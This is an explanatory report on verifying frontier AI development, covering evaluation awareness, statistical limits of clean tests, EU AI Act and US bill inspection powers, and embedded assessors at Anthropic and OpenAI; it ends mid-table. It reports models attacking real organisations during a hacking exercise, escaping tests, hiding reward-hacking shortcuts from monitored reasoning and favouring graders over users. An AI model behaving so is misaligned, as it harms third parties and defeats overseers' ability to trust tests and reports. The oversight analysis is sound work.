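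A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. If Mythos 5.2 behaves the same whether or not it considers this, its good results can be taken at face value. But by AISI's figure, the model did not write about being tested in only 4 per cent of runs, so inspectors have few chances to observe it when the thought had not occurred to it. Even in some of those runs, it may have recognised the test without writing it down.

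Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at the level that indicates such influence, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of the influence's size or direction. This is a serious gap, because a model that becomes more careful under test would get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

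In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

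One recommendation is to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

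An inspector could measure how much obvious signs of a test change a model's behaviour by giving it the same tasks with and without them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the inspector would need about 770 runs of each version. But removing every sign is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. Realism can also be dangerous, since a live internet connection allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people. AISI no longer provides live internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

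### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent trials have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. A model that behaves well in all 300 could therefore still have a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For any large number of trials n with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

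| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if the trials are not independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the inspector learns little more than 30 trials would show. The limit also rises if the grader misses some failures. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, a limit of 1 per cent rises to about 1.25 per cent.

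The calculation also holds only for situations like those in the trials. If a model fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 real uses, a random sample of 300 requests has a 3 per cent chance of including even one. Inspectors can write tests for rare dangers, but the failure rate on those tests does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness reduces the usable sample further. If AISI's 96 per cent figure applied to 300 trials without a failure, only 12 of them would show no sign that the model had considered whether it was being tested. Twelve trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

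Searching past activity avoids some of these problems, because a developer has far more logs than an inspector could produce by running tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. But even a careful review can't find incidents in logs that nobody knew to include. After the incidents came to light, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low.

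### A training error that scores can hide

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program being tested. Developers look for shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, where models often describe them. But if training penalizes those descriptions, the model can learn to omit them while still taking the shortcuts.

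*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

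Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61 per cent during the run. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. If those features track the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

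An inspector who judged the finished model by its reasoning would probably have concluded that training had reduced the shortcuts. The training record would show the error, because it contains the program that calculated the reward and the text given to that program. A licence could require developers to record what every reward program can read. Inspectors could then look for reward programs that can read the model's reasoning, and judge shortcuts by comparing solutions from early and late checkpoints.

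### Which results to accept

A regulator can accept that a model has a capability after one logged success, provided the model did not cheat and had not seen the answer. Developers have little reason to fake success on a dangerous task, so inspectors need to repeat fewer of these tests.

A finding that a model lacks a capability needs much more support than a finding that it has one. The developer should show that the tasks were solvable and that its testers used good tools, many attempts and fine-tuning. The regulator should also repeat some of the tests with private questions. Even then, the finding should expire when the developer trains the model further or when someone publishes a better elicitation method. If the model passes the hardest available tasks, as Mythos 5 did with some of METR's, the scores don't establish an upper limit on its capability, and the regulator should set safeguards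 for a more capable model than they indicate.

A finding that a model did not misbehave is the hardest result to rely on. It can support a claim such as "the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of runs under these conditions" if the developer reports the number of independent trials, the accuracy of the marking, and how much the model's behaviour changes when there are signs of a test. It cannot show that the model will never misbehave in use. A regulator should therefore not let a developer remove monitoring or access controls because of clean tests alone, and should require evidence that those safeguards would still work if the model did misbehave.

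## What the law lets inspectors demand

The checks described so far depend on things that only the developer has, such as weights, job logs, training data and machines for running private tests. A developer can withhold these unless a law gives the inspector a right to them. The strongest such law in force is the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, two bills in Congress would create similar rights, while the state laws already passed rely mainly on what developers publish and report.

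### Two steps under the AI Act

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office usually has to start by asking for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, which covers the training process, the data, the compute and the energy used, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

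The second step is to examine the model itself. *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the answers to an information request were not enough to assess compliance or if the office is investigating a systemic risk at European level. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The first condition could hamper an inspector who wants to check whether a complete-looking answer is true. The office would have to argue that unverified answers are insufficient, or rely on the systemic-risk ground.

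Article 92 mentions only access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission filled in the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, inspectors may now ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
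- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider"

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the connection, so a developer cannot meet the requirement with an interface too slow for serious testing. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, but must consider any contracts they had with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models work with the companies that build them, so this rule may make experts harder to find.

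The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, as far as the evaluation needs it. This uses a legal obligation to keep test questions from the developer, whereas the enclave trials used technical means. The legal approach is weaker in one respect, because the inspectors have to trust that logging is really off on machines the developer runs. Security logs also help detect theft, so switching them off makes the security of the inspectors' own equipment more important.

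### Fines and emergency measures

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3 per cent limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the deterrence rule used earlier for hidden data centres, that maximum would be just enough to deter a breach worth €200 million if the chance of detection was 25 per cent.

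A developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

In urgent cases the Commission can take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation gives one example of an interim measure, keeping a model off the market, and does not mention stopping a training run.

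### How the Commission has used its powers

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first information requests in August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because information requests and model evaluations are unlikely to reveal a run that the developer has left out of its records.

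The next known requests concerned the summer's security incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

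The Commission had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to a demand for weights or employee-level access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size could examine a few models closely, but could not keep inspectors at every large developer throughout a training run.

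### Whether these powers reach a model in training

For a training licence, the timing of access matters as much as its depth. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its definition of a provider also refers to placing a model on the market. A company with a half-trained model could therefore argue that the Commission has nothing to evaluate yet.

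But other parts of the rules suggest that the Commission has authority before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as beginning with its large pretraining run. The power to keep a model off the market would also have little use if the Commission could not act before release.

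The question arose in practice in summer 2026, when models escaped from their developers' own tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes lawyers contesting the Act's reach. According to Euractiv, OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. This does not settle the law, since a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

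The Commission has the strongest case for inspecting a finished model that a developer is about to release in Europe. If the company already sells an older model there, the Commission can probably also ask how the company manages risks during development, though the company could challenge a demand for the new model's checkpoints. The case is weakest for a model that the company intends to keep for its own use, which is a serious limitation because the most capable models may never go on sale.

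Even if the powers apply during training, they suit an investigation better than continuous supervision. The regulation lists the infrastructure "used for hosting" a model, which may not be the cluster that trained it. It does not list job logs or the order of the training data, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission could request them as information under Article 91.

### The FRONTIER Act

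The US bill that comes closest to continuous inspection is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training such a model, so its duties can begin before release. These duties increase with the company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

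| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Published report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

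One provision would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day. This resembles a training licence, but the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government could not refuse it because of what the company planned to train. Salvador's application, by contrast, requires a plan for the run and the regulator's approval of it.

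Under this bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The yearly auditor in the tier below checks whether a developer follows its own rules. The verifier would also judge whether those rules are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

The verifier would get "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes this as access "at any time", but those words are not in the bill's access clause. As the clause is worded, a developer could take a reasonable time to respond, so a surprise inspection might not be possible. The bill does not name compute logs, data samples or checkpoints,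 but all three would probably count as necessary if the verifier could connect them to a catastrophic risk.

A developer could impose security rules on the verifier, but the rules would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and the verifier would have to report any serious restriction on its work. Auditors in the tier below would have less protection, because the developer could forbid them to copy documents or even restrict their notes.

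The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to send a new report. Officials could read the full reports and their supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. They would not have a general right to access the developer's systems themselves, so the quality of the inspection would depend on the verifier.

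The developer would choose its own verifier, so it would be tempted to pick a lenient one. The bill's independence rules partly address this. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for poor work.

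### Orders to stop development

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

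The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. A verifier that discovered the danger would have 72 hours to refer the case. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not use distillation to avoid it.

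At the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day for 50,000 idle chips, a 45-day suspension would cost the developer about $108 million. Defying the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations, so obeying would usually be cheaper. The ordinary penalty for denying a verifier access is lower, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer might prefer to pay that for a few weeks if the records would lead to a suspension, although a court could order it to comply.

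Access would also start late. The government would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If the government took the full 180 days and licensed a verifier immediately afterwards, developers could wait about 18 months from enactment, which is long enough for nine consecutive runs like the 56-day example.

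The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

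### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to give the government code, training data, weights and details of the model's design on request.

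A developer that refused could not release the model, including as open source, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill is more specific about data and weights than the FRONTIER Act, but its main sanction applies to deployment. A company with no plans to release a model would lose little from the ban, so the daily penalty would have to be its main reason to comply.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. During the first year, the department would have to propose a permanent system, including options for licensing and for automatic monitoring of hardware and compute. Under the bill, the government would therefore consider whether to license training runs after it had gathered evidence from testing.

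### What state regulators can verify

California's SB 53, the first of the state frontier laws, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but the developers write them.

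*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the less developed part. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluations and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more bluntly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

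California's regulators can compare a company's published framework with its incident reports and with what employees tell them. If a whistleblower says a company skipped a test its framework promised, the attorney general has a reason to investigate. SB 53 does not provide for routine inspection of compute logs, data or checkpoints. Incident reporting also has gaps. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI agent's hack.

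New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers in these areas, including audit requirements. State attorneys general could instead choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

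California has begun moving towards outside verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, options for mandatory verification and embedded auditors. Giving such auditors a right of entry would probably require new legislation.

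### General investigative powers

A government can sometimes demand records without an AI law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony from a company when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices.

This power applies to AI developers as it does to other companies, regardless of model size. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous skills, investigators could ask for the test logs and question the people who ran the tests. They could also ask about training if a public claim depended on it.

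This power helps establish whether a company told the truth, but it is a poor substitute for licensing inspections. It depends on a suspected violation of consumer law, and the records arrive after the event, so an investigation might not establish that a developer skipped a promised test until months after the run ended. The agency also cannot use a subpoena to obtain records that the developer never created. Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so it does not fill this gap.

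### The laws compared

The two strongest texts, the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, have a similar problem. Neither explicitly requires developers to keep every checkpoint and data batch needed to re-run a training segment, or to send the regulator hashes during the run. The Commission can fine a developer five years after a breach, but the 48 petabytes of checkpoints from the earlier example could be deleted long before then. A training licence would have to impose these duties before training starts.

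The table shows what each law would let an outsider obtain. For the FRONTIER Act, the outsider is the licensed verifier, and the entries assume that the material is reasonably necessary for its assessment.

| Law | Compute | Data | Training record | Checkpoints | Evaluations | When access begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Documents on request | Documents on request | On request, if it exists | Weights of a released model; disputed during training | Results, plus the Commission's own tests | On a formal request or decision; disputed before release |
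| FRONTIER Act, bill | Logs | Records and samples | On request, if it exists | Through access to systems | Unredacted results | After the developer hires a verifier; can include training |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, bill | Not named | Yes | Code and other technical materials | Weights | Government tests | On request, for models over 10^26 operations |
| California's SB 53, in force | No routine access | No routine access | No routine access | No routine access | Published or reported summaries | On publication, at regular reports or after an incident |
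| FTC powers, in force | Relevant documents | Relevant documents | Relevant documents, if they exist | No clear right to test them | Relevant documents and testimony | When an investigation opens |

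## What government testers and embedded assessors see now

Most outsiders who examine frontier models today do so by agreement with the developer, not under a legal power. The agreement sets what they receive, how long they have it and what they may publish. Under these agreements, a few assessors have begun working inside the companies while models are still in training, which goes further than any law in force.

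### Government testing by agreement

In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary and focused on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

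Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It often gets models before public release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2, and it publishes more than CAISI's agreements provide for, including its December findings on monitoring.

Government testers sometimes see more than the final version of a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. It said the assessors it worked with included the US and British institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. OpenAI says it began sharing early checkpoints when it launched GPT-4.

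An early checkpoint gives testers more time, and comparing it with the final version can show what the last months of training changed. But the developer picks which checkpoints to share. A tester with only two checkpoints cannot tell what happened between them, or whether a more worrying version existed.

Testers often have little time with a model. After testing o3 and the smaller o4-mini in 2025, METR complained that it had less time than it had with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more elicitation work would have raised the scores, so a hurried test is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

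The government test with the fullest public record is AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. Few government tests are documented this thoroughly in public. Anthropic and outside researchers published analyses of this one, largely because it went wrong.

### One outside review, step by step

METR is not a government body, but it documents its reviews in unusual detail. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a risk report arguing that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR a version of the report that included five passages left out of the public version, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR asked more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report and received answers, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated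 R&D" section*.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR also reviewed. On 8 May, METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised another review if the final text differed materially from what it had seen.

This kind of review is good at finding gaps in an argument but much less likely to find a false figure, because nearly all the evidence comes from the company under review. METR also had no power to make Anthropic change anything, so the company could have left the report as it was and accepted the criticism.

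In a wider exercise between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. No US law yet required them to show unreleased models to an outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use in their own work. The companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text.

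### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), inviting developers to let the government examine some models before release. The order creates a category called "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models belong to it. A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development.

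The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". Officials can help choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public release may come later. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), some industry officials had wanted 14.

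Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on its questions. But Davis Wright Tremaine warns that secrecy also lets officials widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. And because the benchmark measures only hacking, the review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at attacking computers. CAISI's agreements may cover such a model, but they are voluntary too.

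The order left most details to a framework that agencies had to write within 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but described none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not released it.

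The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers, who has read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, but it cannot have been absolute, because AISI received a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that autumn. The Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch reported in August that the review leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would be an odd exemption, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

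### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) read this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but noted that the same section creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need. On the day Trump signed the order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the voluntary design, but Kristian Stout, a scholar there, feared that classified tests could become informal gatekeeping that favours established companies.

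On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but a July briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service confirms the central fact. The briefing refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, but doesn't name the model or the legal power used.

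Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The wait had lasted 12 days. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

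Critics of different political leanings drew the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary system of approval in advance. The Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. (Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October list of open questions, so the two pieces are one voice.)

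The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases. The order cannot compel developers to take part, and OpenAI and Anthropic both praised it when Trump signed it. A Lawfare article suggests they did so partly because nobody had yet written the framework's terms.

The official's answer is correct about the order but does not fit the GPT-5.6 launch well. OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited for a signal before going further, much as a licence applicant would. But it had no published criteria, deadline for the decision or right of appeal, which normally protect an applicant. The pressure came from export controls, a separate power that the order does not mention. Two cases in one summer are also weak evidence of a permanent system.

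Even if the critics are right, the government has been approving releases, not training. Neither case involved an order to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The 30 days would never apply to a developer that never shared its model with a partner.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

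Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate models for Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

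The first major result came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. It needed to look inside the company to investigate the cause, because a tester with only the released models could have measured how quickly they were improving but would have had little evidence of why.

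Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

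METR reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Its absence matters more because another expert might have read the same data differently. The estimate therefore rests on METR's judgement, which readers cannot test.

On the same day, METR assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations of future models, not observations of current ones,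 so the disagreement about the July models remains. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the announcement.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman similarly promised employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI's rules for them cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and delays before publication.

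NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

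Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in full, which makes it the best guide to what such an agreement contains. Its staff have six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests, those it runs during post-training, detect behaviour such as deception. They receive:

- a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, with their unedited reasoning
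- selected internal evaluations and safety documents
- many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs

OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

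In a broader assignment, six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice it.

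Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for. A test of the finished model might reveal this preference, but not that it grew during training or at which stage. Apollo has also compared checkpoints in ordinary pre-release testing. For GPT-5.6, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison of the released model with earlier versions on deception and sabotage.

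On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot work so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive answer. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report in the spring for a reassuring one.

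### Grading the arrangements

In January 2026, before any of these embedded teams started, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an outside audit can be trusted. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. The errors in the third column are examples that follow from those definitions.

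| Level | Access | Errors an auditor could find | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
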